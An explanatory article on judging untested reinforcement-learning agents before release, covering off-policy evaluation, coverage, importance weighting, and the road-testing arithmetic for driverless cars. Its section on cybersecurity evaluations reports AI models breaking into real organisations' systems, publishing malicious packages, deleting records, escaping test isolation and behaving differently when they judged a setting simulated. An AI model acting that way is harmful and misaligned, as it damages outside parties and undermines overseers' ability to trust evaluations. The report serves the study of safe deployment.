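# Evaluating untested reinforcement-learning agents before deployment

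## Policies, logged data and the two ways of testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a patient, a road or a computer network, is its environment. At each decision, the agent observes the situation (called the "state"), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number the designers define so that higher means better. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes health apps in which the situation includes a person's heart rate and reported stress, and the action is to send or withhold a message on the phone.

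An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Many policies give probabilities rather than a fixed choice, so π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π takes action a in situation s. Training changes the policy to increase rewards, while evaluation measures a fixed policy. If an agent keeps learning after its release, its policy keeps changing, so an evaluation of one version may not apply to later ones.

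A trajectory is one complete run of situations, actions and rewards, and the horizon, H, is the number of decisions in it. Luck enters into any single run, so the quantity of interest is the average total reward over all the runs that the policy would produce if it were deployed. That average is the policy's value:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_H\right]$$

Some definitions multiply each successive reward by one more factor of γ, a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) uses a definition of this kind. Gazi and colleagues explain that this discounting acts much like a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) decisions, or 100 decisions when γ is 0.99.

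### One decision or many

With a horizon of 1, the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, which ends the case. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, where "context" means the situation. The agent's action doesn't affect the next patient or website visitor. In a sequential problem, an action also changes later situations. For example, a noon message suggesting a walk may get someone out of a chair, but it may also be one message too many and lead them to delete the app, leaving the agent with no more decisions to make.

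Agents built from language models often face sequential problems. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, study an orchestrator, a controller that solves a task by calling other models in sequence. At each turn, it either stops or picks a worker and chooses which earlier outputs that worker may read. The reward is a task score between 0 and 1, minus a penalty for each call. With at most K calls, the orchestrator makes at most K + 1 decisions. A new worker early in the task helps only if a later call may read its output, so two changes that each lower the reward on their own can raise it when made together. An evaluation of such a policy therefore has to account for whole trajectories, which is much of what makes it hard.

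### A clinic's appointment reminders

The smallest useful example has a single decision. An invented clinic reminds its patients of appointments by text message or by phone call. Its software chooses at random for each patient, a text with probability 0.8 and a call with probability 0.2, and the clinic records which reminder went out and whether the patient came. The reward is 1 for an appointment kept and 0 for one missed, so a policy's value is simply its attendance rate. These are the records after 100 reminders, with the probabilities under a proposed new policy in the last column:

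| Reminder | Probability now | Number logged | Patients who attended | Attendance rate | Probability under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Call | 0.2 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.9 |
| All | 1.0 | 100 | 54 | 54% | 1.0 |

The random rule now in use is the behaviour policy, meaning the policy, human or machine, whose actions produced the logged data. The new policy, which would call nine patients in ten and which nobody has run, is the target policy. Terms vary by author. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) calls the target policy the "evaluation policy", and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) calls the behaviour policy the "logging policy".

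If receptionists had decided whom to phone, instead of the software choosing at random, they might have picked the patients most likely to come anyway, and the 70% would overstate how well phoning works. A factor that influences both the logged action and the outcome is called a confounder, and random assignment rules out confounding. The example also assumes that one patient's reminder doesn't affect whether another patient attends, which would be false for a couple sharing a phone, and that next month's patients resemble the ones in the log.

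### Running the policy or working from the log

Online evaluation measures a policy by running it in the real environment. The clinic would let the new agent handle its reminders and count how many patients attend. Companies often do this with an A/B test, randomly splitting live users between the old and new systems. For a sequential policy, the evaluator runs a number of trajectories and averages their total rewards. This average is unbiased, meaning it is not systematically too high or too low, whatever the policy or environment, but it still has sampling error. With 100 patients, an attendance rate near 54% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,500 patients, all of whom would get reminders from an untested policy.

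Testing an agent by running it carries little risk when the environment is a computer program. Gazi and colleagues cite the agent that beat champion human players at the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its developers could run it on a vast scale because no real car could crash.

Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from data logged under another policy, the behaviour policy, so the new agent isn't tried on patients. The clinic's log contains four texts for every call, but the target policy would make nine calls for every text. The clinic can correct for this by giving each logged call more weight and each text less. This importance weight is the probability of the logged action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Alternatively, the clinic can fit a model to the log and use it to predict the reward the target policy would receive.

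Neither way of testing can compare an agent's decisions with a set of known correct answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a developer tests a classifier on labelled examples held back from training. It describes off-policy evaluation as "often high-variance or biased".

The comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies directly to the clinic. A held-back photograph of a cat is labelled with the right answer, but the record of a held-back reminder shows only the outcome of the action the clinic took. A patient who got a text and stayed at home might have come after a call. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, trace the difficulty of learning from such records to the same gap, since the data contain each person's outcome either with treatment or without it, but not both.

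Off-policy evaluation can be more accurate than running the target policy itself. Douglas and colleagues prove this for an analyst who knows the target policy and every action's chance of reward, and who uses that knowledge to design the behaviour policy that collects the log. Someone who already knew those chances would hardly need the evaluation, but the result shows how much accuracy depends on the particular log.

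Many organisations test a policy on logged data first and then online. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Horizon, a platform whose learned policy decides whether to send or drop a notification. A set of estimators runs automatically on the old policy's log, and the estimates determine which new policies are worth testing online. Policies that pass this stage are then tested on a fraction of live traffic. Bozkurt (2026) points out in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that estimates from logs can be unreliable, and that online evaluation uses up interactions that could have gone into improving the chosen agent.

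### What "unverified" means

*Offline Policy Comparison under Limited Historical Agent-Environment Interactions* (Dereventsov, Daws and Webster, 2021) discusses "unverified" agents. In the paper's field, communication with people, developers generally cannot deploy such agents just to see how they perform. An unverified agent has been trained and may be excellent, but there is no trustworthy evidence of how it behaves in the real setting.

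High training scores are not enough to show that an agent will work well once deployed. The scores come from a simulator or from the same log that the agent learned from, and training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the simulator. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish the deployment environment, where the agent will finally work, from an assessment environment, where people can observe it more cheaply or safely. They compare this to a driving test, which gauges general ability from a few situations. However, a driving test takes place on ordinary roads, while a simulator's similarity to the real setting needs separate evidence.

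Evidence about a policy also depends on the setting where it was collected. HeartSteps, which prompts people to be more active, was offered first to sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then to adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later to adults with obesity in the Southwest. A policy that had worked well for the Midwestern group would still have been at least partly unverified for the Southwestern one.

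### Three questions about a new policy

Someone who asks whether an agent is good enough may want to know how good it is, which of several candidates is best, or whether it is at least as good as the current system. Evidence that can be used to answer one of these questions may be useless for another.

Answering "How good is it?" requires an estimate of the policy's value. The clinic might need the new attendance rate to decide how many doctors to have on duty. Choosing among candidates requires much less information. Dereventsov and colleagues define policy comparison as sorting the candidates by value, without needing to know the values. An error that shifts every estimate in the same direction then does little harm. Suppose three candidate policies would actually achieve attendance rates of 60%, 65% and 70%. An estimator that returns 40%, 45% and 50% is wrong by 20 points each time but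 ranks them correctly. One that returns 66%, 65% and 64% is wrong by only 4 points on average but ranks the worst policy first.

Researchers therefore score estimators on more than one scale. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists absolute error for judging value estimates, and rank correlation and regret@k for judging choices among policies. Regret@k is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the best policy among the k that the estimator ranked highest. For the second estimator above, regret@1 is 10 points.

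To decide whether to replace its current policy, the clinic compares the attendance rate it has observed under that policy with an off-policy estimate for the new one. An error in the estimate is not offset by a similar error in the observed rate, so if the estimate is far too high, the clinic could adopt a worse policy. However, the clinic doesn't need to know how much better the new policy is, and it can keep the current one when in doubt. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends computing an interval for the new policy's value. Under this rule, the data support deployment if the interval is narrow and lies above the current policy's value, but not if it is wide or includes that value. The observed rate of 54% is itself uncertain by several points, so testing whether the new policy beats 54% is not quite the same as testing whether it beats the current policy.

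### Coverage

Suppose someone proposes that the clinic send a nurse to each patient's door. The log contains no home visits, so it holds no information about how many patients would attend after one. Coverage is the extent to which logged data contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. Where there is no coverage, more data of the same kind cannot help. Liu and Xiong state formally that if the target policy sometimes takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes, in a situation that the behaviour policy can reach, then no number of logged trajectories identifies the reward that follows. One can still guess, using knowledge from outside the log, that a home visit works at least as well as a phone call.

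If μ is the behaviour policy, the requirement is that μ(a | s) > 0 wherever π(a | s) > 0. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) lists overlap, positivity and common support as its usual names. A log can meet the requirement even if it is full of actions that the target policy would never take. The requirement must also hold in each situation separately. If the clinic had telephoned only patients over 70, its log would contain both texts and calls but no evidence of how a thirty-year-old responds to a call. Steier notes that evaluating a given policy requires coverage only along the trajectories that policy would produce, so a log can be good enough to evaluate one candidate but cover too little to find the best policy.

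The reminder log meets the requirement because every patient had some chance of getting either reminder. But the target policy would use calls for 90 of every 100 reminders, and the log contains only 20 calls. Such weak coverage makes weighted estimates more variable and means that a fitted model has to extrapolate further.

Douglas and colleagues show how large the effect can be in a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, of which the target policy uses ten. A behaviour policy that picks uniformly among all 10,000 covers every recommendation in principle, but on average only one in 1,000 of its records will contain any of those ten. When the behaviour policy concentrated on the ten recommendations that looked best on rough estimates, 1,000 records gave the same accuracy as 100,000 from the uniform policy.

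Longer horizons reduce coverage further. Suppose the clinic reminds each patient five times, choosing afresh each time with the same probabilities as before. The target policy would call 59% of patients all five times. The behaviour policy does so for about one patient in 3,000, so a log of 100 patients will almost certainly include nobody who received five calls and might have tired of them.

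## Why an untested agent cannot simply be tried out

The clinic could find out how patients react to five phone calls by phoning some of them five times. This may well be sensible for appointment reminders, since the worst likely result is an annoyed patient and an empty slot. Dereventsov and colleagues are concerned with settings where "ethical, practical, or security considerations" prevent anyone from gathering such evidence freely. Ethical objections can rule out a test even if it would cost almost nothing, and time can also be an obstacle because some tests would take centuries.

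### Harm to the people in the test

In an online evaluation, the people in the test bear the consequences of a bad policy. Suppose the clinic tries its new policy on the 2,500 patients it needs for a precise estimate, but the calls irritate people and attendance falls from 54% to 44%. Patients then miss 250 appointments they would otherwise have kept. If the policy chose treatments for sepsis instead, a ten-point fall in survival among the same number of patients would mean 250 more deaths.

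Gazi and colleagues point out that an agent that interacts with people may injure them, burden them or drive them away. They say these risks limit exploration (trying uncertain actions to learn from them). Driving people away also biases the evaluation, because the users who remain are those who could tolerate the policy.

Under US federal rules for research on people, a review board must find that a medical study's risks are reasonable in relation to its expected benefits. Researchers generally also need each participant's informed consent, although a board can waive this for some studies of minimal risk. Without evidence of how an agent performs, a board cannot weigh the risk of its decisions, and a doctor cannot explain that risk to patients. Off-policy evaluation can supply some of this evidence by estimating the agent's performance from logged data, so it is often a step towards a trial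 rather than a replacement for one.

Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials in which reinforcement learning showed promise for tailoring health support to individuals. The ethical obstacle to such a trial grows with the harm that the agent's worst available action could do. An agent that only chooses whether to send a phone notification can do limited damage even with a very bad policy, but one that sets drug doses could do much more.

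### Robot time and driving miles

Robots that handle objects in a laboratory seldom endanger anyone, but testing them is slow. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) estimate that roughly 10 to 60 trials are feasible for each setting. A person has to reset the objects after each attempt, and large policies take time to compute their actions. With 50 trials each, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that succeeds 80%.

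Much more testing is needed when the failures that matter are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

Suppose that a driverless fleet kills nobody during its test. If F is its true death rate per mile, the chance of completing n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, the tester needs enough miles for a fleet with that rate to have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

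$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

For the human death rate, the result is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. A tester who wanted to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20% would have to wait for about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes still more driving if the improvement is modest. Write λ for the fleet's true death rate and λ_H for the human one. The distance required is

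$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

The figure 1.645 limits the chance of declaring a fleet safer when it is only as safe as human drivers to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet that is 20% safer would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, smaller improvements take far more driving to prove. A fleet that is 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles.

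Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
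| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a fixed and exactly known death rate for human drivers. The American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

One objection is that this arithmetic assumes the tester knows only a car's mileage and its accidents. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, points out that nobody would develop a car without taking abundant precautions, which already give some confidence in it before it drives anywhere. The useful question is then how much the driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair, and good prior evidence can reduce the miles required. But that evidence has to come from somewhere other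 than the road, which brings back the problem of judging a policy before it runs.

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, driverless taxis have driven enough miles to settle some of these questions, but they drove those miles in service. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, or about 3 crashes where the benchmark implies 58. Differences this large take far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the table. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

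Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on fatal crashes alone. Waymo's total mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that would be enough if nobody had died, and the company itself considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

Waymo also could not have used any of these miles to decide whether to release its first driverless car. The company bases such decisions on a "safety case", a structured argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk, backed by test results. After a release, it uses the crash figures to check whether that process worked.

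The miles also come from many different policies. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the programme's effect on road safety, but it provides less evidence about whether the newest version is safe.

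A safety record is also limited to the conditions it covers. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company had already made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Even a long, good record on city streets could not show whether those corrections worked.

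### Tests that do the damage themselves

Agents that operate computers raise a different problem, because the evaluation itself may give them the means to cause harm. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's Claude models, which are language models trained partly by reinforcement learning, had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the causes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

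In the tests, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. As is standard in such evaluations, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

One model published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third stopped its attack after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack.

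Seven runs did all of this. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so someone reading a modest random sample would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic's earlier safety testing had also given no warning of misconduct this serious. It had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

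Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. If so, evaluators can remove much of the security obstacle by building better enclosures. But enclosures can fail even when people configure them as intended. Nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure, OpenAI reported that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Some evaluators also want the agent to have real access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 an internet connection, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems.

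Isolation also makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time, and they took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. An evaluator can make the test more realistic to resolve the doubt, but doing so brings back some of the danger that the simulation was meant to remove.

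### The harm done by not testing

Refusing to experiment can also harm people, because it leaves them under the current policy, which may never have been tested. The clinic never compared its rule of four texts for every call with any alternative. Its staff might be willing to text every patient or to phone every patient, but still object to a trial that randomly assigns patients to one or the other, even though each patient would get something the staff would have been willing to give everyone.

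Waiting to deploy an agent can do great harm. Kalra and Paddock warn that failing to recognise a safer car prolongs the risks of human driving. If all American driving in 2013 had been 20% safer, about 6,500 fewer people would have died that year, but their hundred-car fleet would need five centuries to prove an improvement of that size. Waymo cites another RAND modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

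This argument is strong when there is good reason to think both options are tolerable, as with texts and calls, but it is weaker for an unverified agent. The cars in the RAND model were slightly safer than human drivers by assumption, whereas an evaluator still has to find out whether a particular car is safer. An agent may also do things that nobody would have approved in advance, as happened in the security tests. Even if nobody chose the existing policy on good evidence, it at least has a record of results, such as the clinic's knowledge that about half of its patients turn up.

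The objection does support running a trial promptly once other evidence suggests that the new policy is tolerable, and demanding less proof when the status quo is itself deadly. Kalra and Paddock mention one lower standard, a non-inferiority test, which would only have to show that the new cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers. This could take fewer miles if the cars are actually better. They also recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as results come in. An assessment is still needed before the first trial, because someone has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to enter it.

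### Small logs and narrow logs

The obstacles to testing also restrict the logged data that evaluators use instead, because every record comes from a policy that someone was willing to run. A hospital that will not let an agent try unusual doses will have few records of unusual doses. Dereventsov and colleagues argue that where ethics and expense keep the whole log small, estimating a policy's value is like estimating an average from a handful of draws, and generally cannot be done reliably. They therefore develop methods that need fewer records, and compare policies instead of estimating their values.

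Waiting to collect more records only partly solves the problem. Gazi and colleagues note that society and digital health technology can change within a few years, and people's responses to an agent's actions change with them. Old records may then describe an environment that no longer exists.

Privacy rules narrow the data further. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. For their main experiments, they took conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, and an automatic process removed identifying details before the analysis. Their estimates therefore best represent the remaining conversations,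 and a model might behave differently in the excluded business uses. In medicine, removing personal details can also hide confounders. For example, a patient's age may have influenced both the treatment and the outcome, but an analyst can't correct for this if the age has been removed.

Still, 1.3 million conversations is a large sample. The claim that evaluation before deployment must work from little data is much truer of patients and laboratory robots than of popular online services. But even in a large log, very few records may be relevant to the question. Waymo's 271 million miles include about three crashes with serious injuries, and even if the clinic logged five reminders for each of 10,000 patients, only about three patients would have received five calls.

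## Reweighting recorded outcomes to match a new policy

Importance sampling gives more weight to each of the clinic's logged calls and less to each logged text, so that the weighted log resembles what the new policy would have produced. A pollster who has reached too many pensioners makes the same correction by giving each pensioner less weight and each younger person more. The evaluator needs the log and the probability of each logged action under both the old and new policies, but doesn't need a model of how patients respond.

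*Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) dates the technique to 1949 and its first use in off-policy reinforcement learning to *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* by Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000). Its first users wanted more accurate estimates, as *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) explains. They sampled rare but influential cases more often than those cases would normally occur, then gave them less weight. An evaluator with an old log has to use the old policy's probabilities, which can make the estimate far less accurate.

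### A single decision

The estimate is the average of importance weight times reward over the n records, with π for the target policy and μ for the behaviour policy:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

In the clinic, a logged call gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a logged text gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The 14 patients who came after a call count as 63, and the 40 who came after a text count as 5. Dividing the total of 68 by the 100 reminders gives an estimated attendance rate of 68%, compared with 54% under the present rule.

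The estimate is unbiased because the behaviour policy's probabilities cancel. Write r(s, a) for the average reward of action a in situation s. The behaviour policy takes that action with probability μ(a | s), so the average weighted reward is

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is what the target policy would earn. The cancellation fails without coverage. Suppose the new policy replaced its remaining texts with home visits. The log has no home visits, so a tenth of the policy's decisions would drop out of the sum, and the estimate would be 63% however well the visits worked. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out this bias in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. An evaluator can check for it because the weights would average about 0.9 instead of 1.

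The records used to evaluate the policy must also be separate from those used to design it. If the clinic had designed its policy from these same 100 reminders, it would have favoured whichever kind of reminder happened to do well in them by chance, and the same chance results would inflate the estimate. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the evaluation data to play no part in computing the target policy.

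### Dividing by the weights

The log happened to contain 20 calls, the number the behaviour policy would make on average. If it had instead contained 26 calls and 74 texts by chance, with 18 of the patients called and 37 of those texted attending, phoning would have worked no better than before. Yet the estimate would have risen to 86% because more records carried the large weight, and with 31 calls it could have exceeded 100%.

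Weighted importance sampling, also known as self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With 26 calls, this gives 68%. The estimate always stays within the range of the logged rewards, so a few huge weights cannot push it to an impossible value.

The weighted estimate is somewhat biased when the log is small. With only one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's reward, which on average equals the behaviour policy's value rather than the new policy's. The bias disappears as the log grows. For the clinic, the gain in precision clearly justifies the bias, because the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the unweighted average of the 100 products.

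Nine points is still a wide margin for 100 patients. The 20 calls carry 90% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on 20 people. The effective sample size expresses this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{80\times0.125^2+20\times4.5^2}\approx 25$$

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) defines the effective sample size as the number of equally weighted observations whose plain average would vary as much as the weighted average. Here it is about 25, so the clinic would have learned about as much by trying the new policy on 25 patients. That is too few to rule out that the new policy is no better than the old one.

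Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, warn that the effective sample size is itself random and does not directly yield a guarantee. Deriving a lower confidence bound from the weights takes further work.

### Ten decisions

For a sequential policy, the evaluator multiplies the ratios along the whole trajectory:

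$$w_{1:H}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

A trajectory's probability also depends on the chance that a patient reacts to a reminder in a particular way. Given the situation and action, that chance is the same under both policies, so it cancels and the evaluator doesn't need to know it. Multiplying the trajectory's total reward by this product again gives an unbiased estimate.

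Now let the clinic choose a reminder several times for each patient, with the same probabilities each time:

| Reminders per patient | Patients given only calls by the target policy | Patients given only calls in the log | Largest weight | Logged trajectories worth one from the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 81% | 1 in 25 | 20 | 17 |
| 5 | 59% | 1 in 3,125 | 1,845 | 1,107 |
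| 10 | 35% | 1 in 9.8 million | 3.4 million | 1.2 million |

The last column is the average squared weight, which is 4.0625 for one decision and is multiplied by 4.0625 with each additional decision. With ten reminders, a typical logged patient gets two calls and eight texts and has a weight of about one millionth, so nearly all the information comes from patients who rarely appear in the log.

Even a log of 1.2 million trajectories would usually give a misleading estimate. There is an 88% chance that it contains no patient who got ten calls, and the evaluator then has no data on the 35% of patients who would get ten calls under the target policy. In that case, the unnormalised estimate is usually too low. If the log does contain one such patient, and that patient keeps seven appointments, they alone add about 19 to the estimated average number of appointments kept, although nobody can keep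 more than ten. The estimate is still unbiased, because rare, very large overestimates balance the common underestimates across many logs, but a clinic with one log can't average over them.

Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of a standard test problem, in which a car must rock itself out of a valley. They scaled total rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and limited each trajectory to 20 decisions. A single weighted reward could in principle reach about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

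*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates exactly how the variance of the trajectory weight grows in a simulated programme of home visits to families, where the two policies are closer to each other than the clinic's. The variance rises from 2.8 at four decisions to 256 at 16 and 5.8 billion at 64. The survey also estimates the variance from 100,000 simulated runs, but this estimate is lower for 64 decisions than for 32, which cannot be right. The runs responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear.

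An effective sample size calculated from a log can mislead in the same way. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that the formula gives a value between 1 and the number of records. If the clinic had 500 patients with ten reminders each, the true effective sample size would be less than a thousandth of a patient, but the formula would still return at least 1. A result near 1 therefore shows that the weights have failed, but not how badly.

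The problem is worse for language models if each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a decision. Suppose two versions of a model are so similar that each token multiplies the average squared weight by only 1.01. After 1,000 tokens, about 21,000 responses from the old version would carry as much information as one response from the new version.

### Weighting each reward separately

A patient's third appointment cannot depend on the tenth reminder, so there is no reason to multiply its reward by the ratios for reminders four to ten. Per-decision importance sampling leaves them out:

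$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} w^{(i)}_{1:t}\,R^{(i)}_t$$

This is also unbiased. The survey shows the difference in a log of 12 engine-maintenance trajectories, each with four decisions. The behaviour policy keeps or replaces an engine with equal probability, while the target policy follows a fixed rule based on mileage. The ratio is 2 for a logged decision that agrees with the rule and 0 for one that disagrees.

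Five trajectories agree with the rule at the first decision, but only one agrees at all four. That trajectory has a weight of 16, and the other 11 have a weight of zero. The ordinary estimate is therefore 16 times its reward of 2.22, divided by 12, or 2.97. The true value is 2.05. The per-decision estimate also uses the first rewards of the other four trajectories that agreed at the first decision, and gives 1.84. Weighted importance sampling gives 2.22, the reward of the only trajectory with nonzero weight.

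With ten decisions, 21 of the survey's 40 simulated logs had no surviving trajectory at all, which left the weighted estimate undefined.

Jiang and Li report that combining per-decision weights with self-normalisation is generally considered the most practical method in this family. The home-visit simulation supports this view. With 500 trajectories of 64 decisions, the typical error was 285% of the true value for ordinary importance sampling and 206% for the per-decision version, but 29% after self-normalisation. Self-normalisation helps partly by keeping the estimate within the range of logged rewards, which limits the error even when very few trajectories carry any weight.

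### When nobody recorded the probabilities

The clinic's software made its choices with known probabilities. Doctors do not record how likely they were to choose another dose, so an analyst has to fit a model that estimates the probability of each choice from the patient's record, then divide by that estimate. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, does this with a logistic regression over four classes of treatment.

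Estimated probabilities can work better than the true ones. In the log where the clinic happened to make 26 calls, the software's probability of a call was 0.2, but the observed frequency was 0.26. Dividing by 0.26 instead of 0.2 lowers the weight of a call to 3.46 and the estimate from 86% to 67%. This removes the effect of the chance surplus of calls, because the observed frequency includes that surplus.

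Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that this often happens in sequential problems too, provided the analyst estimates the behaviour policy from the same records used in the evaluation. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, proved that the estimated probabilities reduce variance in large samples. In small samples they also add bias, and the bound on it grows exponentially with the horizon. A hospital with a few hundred patients and long stays may therefore benefit little.

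These results assume that the fitted model can describe how people made the decisions. When the survey used a deliberately wrong behaviour model in its home-visit simulation, with 16 decisions, the per-decision estimate was on average 79 too high, even though no family could earn a total reward above 16. With the right probabilities, the average error was below 0.1. In a hospital, the model may be wrong because the doctors acted on information missing from the record, and better fitting cannot correct that.

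Analysts often cap extreme weights to limit their effect on the estimate. *EHR-MPC* caps the ratio for each decision at 10. *Stable Asynchrony* explains that capping reduces variance but adds bias. For example, capping the clinic's call weight at 3 would lower the unnormalised estimate from 68% to 47%, making a better policy look worse than the present one.

### Five hundred patients with the information of two

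Clinical records show what the weights do in practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients every four hours. The evaluation used 500 set-aside patients with an average of 9.6 decisions each, close to the clinic's ten reminders.

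Pei and colleagues' main policy uses a language model to propose treatments and a second model to rank them. Its effective sample size was 1.9, and a single patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. A more conventional reinforcement-learning policy had an effective sample size of 1.0, and a language model without special training had 2.1. They calculated these figures after capping the ratios at 20.

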